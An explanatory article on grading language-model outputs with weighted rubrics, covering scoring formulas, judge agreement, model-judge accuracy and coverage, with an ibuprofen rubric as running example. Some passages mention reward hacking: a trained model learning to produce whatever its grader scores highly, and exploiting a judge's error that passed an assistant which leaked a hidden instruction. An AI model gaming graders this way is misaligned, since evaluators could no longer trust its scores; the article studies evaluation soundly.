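# Grading AI outputs with rubrics: how to check that the criteria cover the cases that matter

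## What does it mean to grade with tests written in words?

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists statements about a piece of work, each worth a number of points. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and lab reports. In the past few years, AI researchers have adopted them to grade large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on tasks that have no single right answer. A simple program can check whether a model multiplied 17 by 24 correctly, but not whether a letter to a landlord is persuasive or whether a piece of medical advice leaves out something important.

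Each statement in a rubric is a criterion, and a judge decides whether the response meets it. The judge can be a person, but reading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use another language model, which receives the request, the response and the criterion and returns a yes or a no. Each criterion has a weight, which is the number of points a response gains or loses by meeting it. The weight is positive if the criterion describes desirable behaviour and negative if it describes a mistake or a harm. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains rubrics for 1,100 legal and financial questions. The professionals who wrote the rubrics first picked one of six levels for each criterion, from "critically important" (8 to 10 points) down to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), and then a number within that level.

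Rubrics vary in length. Those in PRBench have 10 to 30 criteria each. *Autorubric* (2026) describes ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with an average of about 14 criteria per question. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) counts 16 to 77 criteria per task in the DRACO rubrics.

As a much smaller example, suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache, and the model replies that an adult can take 200 to 400 mg, preferably with food.

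| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| States a single adult dose of 200 to 400 mg | 5 | Yes |
| States the daily limit for use without a prescription (1,200 mg) | 4 | No |
| Names conditions, such as a stomach ulcer or kidney disease, that call for a doctor's advice first | 4 | No |
| Suggests taking it with food | 1 | Yes |
| Advises taking a second anti-inflammatory painkiller, such as naproxen, at the same time | −6 | No |

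### The comparison with software tests

This table resembles a set of unit tests, which are short programs that each check one small part of a larger program. If a function converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, a unit test feeds it 212 and checks that 100 comes back. According to a chapter in a Manning textbook, a unit test verifies a small piece of code quickly and in isolation. The testing chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, which Abseil hosts online, adds that small tests are deterministic, meaning the same code produces the same result every time, so engineers can run them constantly while they work.

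Much of this also applies to rubrics. The criterion about the daily limit concerns one fact, so a judge can check it without rating the answer as a whole. When a response fails it, developers know what is missing, and they couldn't learn that from a score of 6 out of 10. The list also stays fixed, so developers can grade next month's model on the same criteria as this month's.

The comparison breaks down when someone has to run the test. A computer executes a unit test, and the test means whatever the code does. As *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out, nobody can directly compute whether a response satisfies a criterion in ordinary language, so the criterion's meaning in practice depends on the judge. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts, and several models, mark which criteria two AI systems' responses met on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters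 agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The two experts reached 0.589 with each other. The better model judges reached about 0.60 with the experts, and the weakest reached 0.535. A good model judge was therefore about as close to an expert as a second expert was. This is reassuring about the model but less so about the test, because the experts' own agreement was well short of perfect. In a separate check, independent experts had accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate and relevant, so it seems that experts can approve of a criterion and still disagree about whether a given response meets it.

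Some of that disagreement comes from the wording. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that rubrics are written in natural language and so can be ambiguous. An author can at least fix the wording. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), researchers compared human and model verdicts on a checklist for appraising published studies, used the disagreements to find unclear items, and revised them. Agreement rose, both with and without a correction for chance.

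Rubrics also differ from unit tests in how the results are combined. A software team normally wants every unit test to pass before it ships. A rubric adds up points, so several minor strengths can make up for a serious omission. *ExecRubrics* notes that this assumes criteria contribute to quality independently and in proportion to their weights. That assumption is doubtful for the ibuprofen question, because stating the right dose is worth less if the same response recommends doubling up on painkillers.

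### Two ways to add up the points

Two formulas are in common use, and they give the ibuprofen response noticeably different scores. The first divides the points earned by the points possible, counting only positive weights as possible:

(5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 6/14 = 0.43

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that the denominator excludes negative weights because the best a response can do on a harmful criterion is avoid meeting it, which earns no points. With those weights excluded, a perfect response scores exactly 1.

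The second formula gives credit for avoiding harm. It takes the size of each weight, ignoring the sign, and asks what share of the total lies on criteria with the correct outcome, meaning a desirable thing present or a harmful thing absent:

(5 + 1 + 6) ÷ (5 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 6) = 12/20 = 0.60

Akyürek and colleagues call this the min-normalised score and write it in an equivalent form, as the response's distance from the worst possible total divided by the distance between the worst and best totals. Here the worst total is −6 and the best is 14, so a response with 6 points scores 12/20, or 0.6.

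If the response also recommends naproxen, it loses 6 points under the first formula and its score drops to 0/14, or 0. Under the second formula, it doesn't earn the 6 points for avoiding harm, and its score drops to 6/20, or 0.30.

| Response | Points earned over points possible | Weighted share of correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the criteria worth 5 and 1, avoids the harm | 0.43 | 0.60 |
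| Meets the criteria worth 5 and 1, does the harm | 0 | 0.30 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.30 |
| Does the harm and nothing else | −0.43 | 0 |

Both columns rank the responses in the same order. This is always true for a single rubric, because the second formula just shrinks every response's distance from a perfect 1 to 14/20 of what it was. But the choice of formula can change whether a response passes a fixed mark (the first response passes a threshold of 0.5 on one scale and fails on the other), and it changes the result of averaging over many tasks.

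When scores are averaged across tasks, the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gives the harmless ibuprofen answer and another gives the harmful one. On a second task, whose rubric has no negative criteria, both formulas give the harmless model 0.40 and the harmful model 0.75. The harmless model's average is higher under the first formula, 0.41 to 0.38, but lower under the second, 0.50 to 0.53. The ranking changes, even though the answers are the same, because the harm lowers the ibuprofen score by 0.43 under the first formula and by only 0.30 under the second.

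The second formula is less sensitive to how criteria are phrased. A rubric writer could reword the naproxen criterion as "does not advise a second anti-inflammatory painkiller" and give it a weight of +6. Under the first formula, the harmless response's score would rise from 0.43 to 0.60 even though the response had not changed. The second formula gives 0.60 with either wording. Akyürek and colleagues use it to compare models within categories of criteria, because in some categories a task has only negative criteria and the first formula would divide by zero. For their headline results, they keep the first formula and count any negative model average as zero.

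*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately keeps negative scores instead of applying a floor, on the grounds that a wrong answer that also contains fabrications is misleading and so worse than an unhelpful one. The second formula also keeps that distinction, but it gives an empty answer 0.30. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and prunes rubrics automatically, flags most negative criteria for rewriting because a response that says nothing passes them. It exempts necessary safety criteria, and the naproxen criterion would presumably qualify.

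### From marking schemes to unit tests

The rubric came to AI from educational measurement. A typical school rubric is a grid, with aspects of the work down one side and levels of achievement along the other. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of rubric by how detailed they are. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks the work down into yes-or-no propositions, as the ibuprofen table does.

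The yes-or-no form has a short history in AI. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed from software testing to create CheckList, a structured set of behavioural tests for language software. TICK, which Jonathan Cook and colleagues published in 2024, had a language model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction, so nobody had to write one by hand. At the end of that year, *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) made the analogy with unit tests explicit by proposing "natural language unit tests". For a question about electronic health records, one test was whether the response explains the effect on patient care. They also trained a model, LMUnit, to judge responses on such tests. It can give reasons, and it returns a graded score, which developers can turn into a pass or a fail.

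Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested whether explicit criteria help people agree. They gave 15 experienced annotators 20 queries, with competing responses to each, and divided the annotators into three groups. The first group chose the response it preferred. The second assessed each response against a five-point quality specification before choosing. The third answered four to eight tests per query before choosing. Four other experienced annotators had written these tests to check that a response was accurate and grounded in the documents supplied with the query.

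| Group | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.04 | 71% |
| Quality specification | 0.32 | 80% |
| Unit tests | 0.52 | 86% |

Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance correction to more than two raters, is the more informative column. People choosing between two responses will often agree by chance, and a kappa of 0.04 means that chance accounts for nearly all of the 71% agreement. The improvement is large, but the study is small and measures only consistency. Annotators who have just answered the same six questions will tend to notice the same things, even if those aren't the things that matter. After completing the tests, annotators preferred the response that passed the most tests 89% of the time. In the remaining cases, they may have chosen based on something the tests missed or weighted badly.

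### What the scores are for

One use of a rubric is to compare models. Each model answers the same requests, the judge applies the same criteria, and the average scores determine the ranking. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, is the best-known example. Because each criterion is scored separately before the scores are summed, an evaluator can also compare models on particular criteria. On a group of PRBench criteria about international tax law, for instance, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16.

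The other use is to train a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own responses rather than from correct answers to copy. The model produces several responses to a request, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Something outside the model gives each response a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. It repeats this over many thousands of requests, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

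The reward is easy to supply in mathematics and programming, where software can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against its tests. In other fields, a rubric can supply it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the mathematical case as the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion (the response is correct) and a weight of 1. Their own method uses more criteria and a language model as judge. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each, using a reference answer as a guide. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It produced 16 responses to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and an algorithm called GRPO used the scores to adjust the model. Standard GRPO uses only each response's score relative to the others for the same question, scaled by their spread, so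 the two scoring formulas give the same result as long as negative scores are not cut off.

Gunjal and colleagues give each "pitfall" criterion in their sample rubrics a weight of −1. When they calculate the reward, however, they give pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential point. They describe pitfalls as positive statements, such as that the response avoids misinformation, so a response earns points for meeting them. This amounts to the second formula, and it works only if the wording of each criterion matches the sign of its weight. In their printed samples, it does not always match. In one pitfall, the answer "must not" make a certain assumption about solubility. In another, the response "does not mention" the risks of overcorrecting a patient's blood chemistry. A good answer meets the first but not the second, so a judge that takes both literally will score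 one of them backwards, whether pitfalls have positive or negative weights.

The training still worked. Compared with a model whose reward came from a judge marking each response out of ten without a rubric, the best rubric method improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is in some ways better evidence, because multiple-choice questions have known answers. HealthBench is graded with rubrics, and the grader here was GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the rewards in training. A model that had learned to produce whatever GPT-4o-mini scores highly (a form of reward hacking) would therefore also do well on HealthBench.

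A further experiment, with training and test questions both from HealthBench, separates the rubric from the reference answer behind it:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by humans | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

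Either ingredient alone produces about two thirds of the gain. The best method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten, which beat the weighted sum of separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. For training, at least, the list of criteria seems to matter more than the arithmetic that the unit-test analogy suggests.

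The two studies disagree about how specific that list should be. Gunjal and colleagues got poor results from using one generic list for every question, because it missed what each question required. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that when LMUnit had to pick the better of two responses, eight general questions about matters such as accuracy and clarity clearly outperformed tests generated for each query. The tasks differ, so the results may not conflict. But the rubrics that did well in training were mostly based on a reference answer, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues say they had not solved how to write good query-specific tests.

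## What makes a single criterion checkable?

A criterion is checkable when judges who read the same response reach the same verdict, for the reason the criterion's author intended. Guidelines for rubric writers largely agree on how to achieve this. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs rubrics after an adversarial response exposes a defect, instructs a model to check that each criterion tests one requirement, states the facts a judge needs and what counts as a pass, and does not reward something another criterion already rewards. For each property, the table shows an ibuprofen criterion that lacks it and a repaired version.

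| Property | Bad wording | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one thing | States the adult dose and the daily limit | Two criteria, one for the dose and one for the limit |
| Contains the facts | States the correct daily limit | States the daily limit for use without a prescription (1,200 mg) |
| Shows where passing begins | Warns adequately about health conditions | Names at least two conditions, such as a stomach ulcer or kidney disease, that call for a doctor's advice first |
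| Does not repeat another | "States the daily limit (1,200 mg)" alongside "Warns against taking more than three 400 mg tablets a day" | One criterion that accepts the limit in milligrams or in tablets |

The ibuprofen response in the previous section gave a dose but no daily limit. If one criterion asks for both, a strict judge will fail that response and a lenient judge may pass it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) advises splitting most criteria that contain "and". This is a good rule of thumb, though "recommends taking ibuprofen and naproxen together" contains an "and" and still describes a single mistake.

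A criterion that leaves out the facts tests the judge's knowledge as well as the response. "The correct daily limit" is also ambiguous, since doctors can prescribe more than 1,200 mg a day. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that a judge should not have to search for the answer, so a criterion about the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics should list their names. An experiment with exam questions suggests that including the answer matters a great deal. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap judges with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric.

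The pass boundary is harder to get right. The original ibuprofen table required "conditions, such as a stomach ulcer or kidney disease", which leaves open whether one condition is enough. Requiring "at least two" settles that, but the number is somewhat arbitrary, and a response that names only kidney disease now gets no credit. A closed list would be even easier to judge, but a response that names pregnancy and heart failure would fail if the author forgot to list them.

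Overlap between criteria distorts the score even when judges agree perfectly. Redundant criteria inflate the penalty for a single error, according to *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026). If both versions of the daily limit carry a weight of 4, the points possible rise from 14 to 18, and a response that leaves out the limit loses 8/18 of the score (0.44) instead of 4/14 (0.29).

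Criteria with negative weights also need to distinguish making a mistake from warning against it. The software framework *Autorubric* instructs its judges to count such a criterion as met only if the response makes the mistake. The criterion "Mentions taking naproxen with ibuprofen" would penalise responses that warn against the combination.

### Measuring agreement

An author can test whether a criterion is decidable by having two or more judges mark the same responses independently. Suppose two judges mark 100 responses on two of the ibuprofen criteria:

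| | Names at least two conditions | States a single dose of 200 to 400 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say yes | 40 | 92 |
| Only judge A says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Only judge B says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Both judges say no | 40 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 92.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.04 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the verdicts match. Kappa compares this with the agreement two judges would reach if each kept the same overall rate of yeses but handed them out at random:

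kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the dose criterion, each judge says yes to 96 responses. By chance, both would say yes 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of the time and both would say no 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time, for a total of 92.3%. The observed agreement of 92% is no better than chance. Agreement is high because nearly every response states the dose, but the judges disagreed on all eight responses that either of them marked as a failure. With three or more judges, an author can average kappa over all pairs of judges or use Fleiss' kappa.

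Real data look much the same. RiceChem is a set of 1,240 student answers to college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants marked on 27 yes-or-no criteria. *Autorubric* reports how well a model judge matched their marks on each criterion. On each of two criteria, the judge agreed with the teaching assistants on 27 of 29 answers (93.1%), but kappa was 0 for one and 0.473 for the other. The difference comes from one answer, on the criterion with the higher kappa, that both the judge and the teaching assistant marked as failing. When nearly every answer passes a criterion, a kappa near zero may therefore mean only that the sample has too few failures, not that the wording is bad, and the rubric's author should add some failing responses.

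A clearly negative kappa is more informative. One RiceChem criterion gives a point to an answer that "partially explains" a relationship between two kinds of energy, and the judge matched the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, for a kappa of −0.385. *Autorubric* attributes this to the known difficulty of grading partial credit, but the wording probably contributed too. A separate criterion gives two points for the full explanation. The teaching assistants credited 41.9% of students with the full explanation and only 17.1% with the partial one, so they must have treated the two as alternatives at least most of the time. But the judge was given only one criterion at a time, and the words "partially explains" don't clearly exclude a full explanation.

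High agreement also doesn't show that verdicts are correct. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but a model can repeat the same mistake each time. Different models can share a mistake too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without explanations. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. An author who tests a criterion only with models may therefore mistake a shared misreading for clear wording, so at least some of the verdicts should come from people.

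### How accurate are model judges?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 checks, each pairing one criterion with one piece of work. The work was either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), or the complete record of a coding agent's actions, averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every check and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

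The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work did not meet. A judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
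| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models were about as accurate as the people, and newer models have come out since. But the criteria were unusually clean because Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original ones as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

In most of the remaining errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as satisfying the whole criterion or added requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording. In one case, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant revealed a hidden instruction in refusing. The criterion was that the assistant keep its instructions hidden, and the judge marked it as met because the assistant had not given up the key. A model can learn to exploit errors like this one during training, because the response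 still earns the points.

Changing the judge's instructions helped some models and hurt others. On coding records, a prompt that required criteria to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A majority vote over repeated verdicts helped more reliably, but most of the gain came within three to five votes.

Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily make up for what a criterion leaves out. On 819 held-out RiceChem verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash matched the teaching assistants 78.0% of the time in early 2026. In September, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three newer inexpensive models on the same benchmark and got 76.1% to 79.2%. Adding five marked examples per criterion raised Gemini 3 Flash to 80.7%. Earlier researchers had reached 86.8% with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, by training it on the teaching assistants' marks. The newer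 judges presumably have enough chemistry knowledge, but they lack information about how these teaching assistants decided whether an answer met a criterion. At least part of that information can be written into the criterion.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, instead measured how far a judge's total score falls from an expert's. It tested five grading methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents ordering DNA. The simplest method gave the judge the whole rubric in one call. Two others split the work. For the biology and DNA tasks, the judge marked each required item in a separate call. For the essays and harmful requests, another model first broke the rubric into smaller criteria. The figures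 are average errors as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Task | GPT-4.1, whole | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

Grading with the whole rubric produced less error than splitting it for all five models on every task except the biology answers, where splitting helped the three smaller models. Some of these differences are within the margin of error. With the whole rubric, GPT-4.1's essay grades were also closer to the experts' than those of three non-expert graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

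This is evidence against having a model break up a rubric that someone wrote as a whole. It is weaker evidence about criteria that an expert wrote separately from the start, because a model wrote the smaller criteria for the essays and harmful requests, and their weights were fitted to synthetic responses. The judges were also older models, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

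### One criterion at a time, or all at once

*Autorubric* makes a separate model call for each criterion by default, mainly to limit the halo effect, in which a judge who likes one aspect of a response scores it higher on the others. It is unclear whether this effect is stronger in models than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 model judges with human essay graders, and the group with the stronger effect switched when the researchers changed how they calibrated the comparison.

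The best evidence for judging each criterion in a separate call comes from *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on whether responses follow instructions. GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole list. In another test, three judges gave the same set of responses overall scores ranging from 55% to 80% when they marked whole lists without reasoning first. When they reasoned about one criterion at a time, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

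The accuracy comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. To build the benchmark, Pan and colleagues had four models mark whole lists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. They then had the models mark the remaining criteria without the rest of the list, and used those verdicts to produce the reference labels. The benchmark therefore contains only criteria on which the models had disagreed when grading whole lists, and its labels come from the competing method.

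Rao and Callison-Burch used human labels and found much less difference. In 27 comparisons, grading the whole rubric in one call was clearly better than separate calls in two, clearly worse in two, equivalent in 16 and inconclusive in seven. It also cut costs by 19% to 45%. But most of their responses were short, with ten criteria or fewer. For long coding records, Peng and colleagues found that every model they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. For research reports, the changes in accuracy were small, with some gains and some losses. Separate calls seem worth the money when the work is very long or the judge is weak. Otherwise, an author can try both methods on a sample.

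### Choosing scales and weights

A yes-or-no criterion is easier to mark exactly than a graded one. *Autorubric* tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, although it was within one step in 85% to 93% of cases. Part of the difference in exact matches arises because a guess between two options is right more often than a guess among five.

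Graded scales can also hide a consistent bias. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models rate essays by learners of English. Human raters had put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, but none of the models put more than 4.2% there. The raters may have followed conventions that the criteria did not mention, but that can't be the full explanation, because a second classifier given the same wording matched the human ratings about as often as the raters matched one another.

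A partial remedy from educational measurement is to describe each level by something a judge can observe. For example, a judge can observe whether a response "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources", but not whether it "demonstrates excellent research". For the ibuprofen warning, an author could give no credit for no warning, half credit for general advice to ask a doctor, and full credit for naming two conditions. This is fairer to the response that names only kidney disease, but the author has to define another boundary. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, also allows partial credit on criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet.

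Rubric authors usually weight each criterion by how important they think it is. In ResearcherBench, researchers gave 35% of criteria a weight of 1 for useful details, 51% a weight of 2 for supporting points, and 14% a weight of 3 for core findings. If experts have already given each answer a total mark, regression can recover the weights they used in practice. It finds the weights that come closest to those marks when added up over the criteria each answer meets. On three of the four RiceChem questions, the recovered weights were very near 1 or 2 and accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

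On the fourth question, the criteria accounted for only 54%. Some of the shortfall is a recording problem. Graders marked 13 students' answers as a whole and gave them full marks, although every criterion was recorded as "false". But graders also adjusted the total by one or two points for 51 of the 298 students, about one in six, because the criteria did not add up to the mark they thought the answer deserved.

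### What small checks can miss

Small checks make judges more consistent, as the LMUnit study found when annotators answered short tests before choosing a response. But a response can fail as a whole even if each of its parts passes. Suppose a model writes, "Take 400 mg with food every two hours. The daily limit is 1,200 mg." The dose, the limit, and the advice about food are all right, but the interval is wrong. A person who follows the schedule will reach the daily limit with the third dose, four hours after the first, without any warning that the interval was wrong.

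The author needs another criterion for how the dose and the limit fit together, such as "A person who follows the stated dose and interval for 24 hours takes no more than 1,200 mg". Merging the dose and the limit back into one criterion would not help, since the response contains both. The new criterion still has a yes-or-no answer and a clear boundary, but the judge has to find two numbers in the response and do a calculation, so agreement will probably be lower. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, most judges did worst on instructions whose requirements depend on one another.

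## What does it mean for a rubric to cover what matters?

A rubric's coverage is the share of important requirements that at least one of its criteria tests. If no criterion mentions a particular danger, a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still give a dangerous answer a high score. Coverage depends both on whether the criteria test every important quality of a response and on whether they do so in every important situation.

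The ibuprofen rubric suits a healthy adult. Suppose its author also uses it to grade answers about a pregnant woman, a man who takes blood thinners, and a six-year-old. The author can draw a grid with qualities down the side and situations across the top, leaving out the minor criterion about food.

| What the answer should do | Healthy adult | Pregnant woman | Man on blood thinners | Child of six |
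|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a suitable dose and daily limit, or advise against ibuprofen | Tested | Wrong test | Wrong test | Wrong test |
| Give the warnings that apply to this person | Tested | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Avoid recommending a harmful combination of medicines | Tested | Tested | Empty | Tested |
| Say which headaches need urgent care | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

"Wrong test" means that a criterion applies but rewards the wrong answer. The rubric gives points for an adult dose of ibuprofen even when the patient is a child, is in later pregnancy, or takes blood thinners. A child's dose depends on weight or age, and doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in the other two cases. Suppose an answer tells a parent to give the child 400 mg with food, up to 1,200 mg a day, and to ask a doctor first if the child has a stomach ulcer or kidney disease. It would earn all 14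 points, which is a false pass. A better answer, which asks for the child's weight and refers the parent to the label on a children's product, would earn none.

The bottom row is empty for everyone, so the author has forgotten a quality. A severe headache that comes on within seconds can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, which a healthy adult needs to know too. The other gaps appear only when the author considers more people. If all 16 cells matter, coverage is 3 out of 4 (75%) for the healthy adult but 5 out of 16 (31%) for the whole grid.

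In a benchmark such as PRBench, each request has its own rubric, so a question about a six-year-old would have its own criteria. If the benchmark has no request about a situation, that situation goes untested, however good the existing rubrics are. But people who ask about ibuprofen don't always mention that they are pregnant. A good answer to the general question has to raise the possibility, so the rubric for that question also needs a criterion about pregnancy.

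Filling every cell is rarely practical. Ten qualities and ten situations make 100 cells, and combined situations, such as being pregnant and taking blood thinners, add more. Authors therefore have to pick the cells where a bad answer is most likely or would do the most harm. The grid also contains only the rows and columns its author thought of. An author who doesn't know that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen won't think to add a column for people who have already taken one of those remedies.

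### Other meanings of "coverage"

Some benchmarks use "coverage" to describe the response rather than the rubric. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the points an AI system's research report earns divided by the points possible. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) illustrates this with a question about making language models better at reasoning over long texts. The four criteria concern model architecture (weight 0.3), training (0.25), strategies at the time of use, such as retrieval (0.25), and evaluation (0.2). A report that addresses all of these except the strategies has a coverage score of 0.75. The score would be the same whether the four criteria captured nearly everything that matters about the question or only half of it.

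A coverage score of this kind also depends on the judge. *Autorubric* scores OpenAI's Deep Research on ResearcherBench at 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash, using the same rubrics. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses "rubric coverage" in much the same way, with five levels of credit per criterion. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), however, coverage is the share of an expert's criteria that a generated rubric matches, so it measures the rubric itself.

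### What software testers learned about coverage

Software engineers have the same problem, since a program can pass all its tests and still contain errors. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that testing can show their absence under certain conditions. They started from a test adequacy criterion, which is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. Such a rule is reliable if a program passes either all or none of the sets of tests that satisfy it. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one of those sets reveals the error.

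If a rule has both properties, passing one adequate set of tests proves a program correct. Suppose the program contained an error. Because the rule is valid, some adequate set of tests would reveal it. Because the rule is reliable, the program would then fail every other adequate set too, including the one the engineers ran.

Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) that researchers soon showed no computable rule has both properties. Reliability without validity is of little use. If no adequate set of tests can reveal a certain error, all of them will agree in passing the program. Agreement between judges is similarly of little use when a rubric omits pregnancy, because they can agree on every criterion it does include.

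Software engineers therefore turned to measurable approximations. The simplest is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Pezzè and Young (2007) distinguish adequacy, which a set of tests either achieves or doesn't, from coverage, which is the fraction of obligations the tests satisfy, such as 85 out of 100. They warn that coverage is only a proxy for thoroughness.

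An example in the textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) shows why. It involves a function that decodes web text, in which a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for one character. The function multiplies the first digit by 16 and adds the second. If a programmer types 6 instead of 16, a test with the code %0D runs the faulty line and still gets the right result, because 0 × 6 equals 0 × 16. The line counts as covered, but the test misses the error. A rubric author makes a similar mistake by filling the pregnancy cell with the criterion "Mentions pregnancy", because an answer could meet it while wrongly saying that ibuprofen is safe until birth.

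In the other example, the specification requires the function to skip certain control characters, but the programmer forgot to write code for this. Tests can run every statement and still not reveal the omission, because statement coverage counts only code that exists. A rubric author who works only from a collection of model answers runs the same risk. If all the answers leave out which headaches need urgent care, nothing in them will suggest a criterion for it.

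### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested how coverage relates to fault detection in five large Java programs. They built 31,000 test suites, each with 3 to 3,000 tests drawn at random from those the developers had written. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of small artificial faults it detected.

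Coverage correlated with fault detection at least partly because larger test suites have higher coverage and also detect more faults. Across suites of different sizes, the rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that a suite with higher coverage always detected more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage did hardly any better. They concluded that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective, although low coverage may reveal an inadequate one.

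At the same conference, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reported in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many artificial faults a suite detects. They compared suites from many projects instead of thousands of suites from a few.

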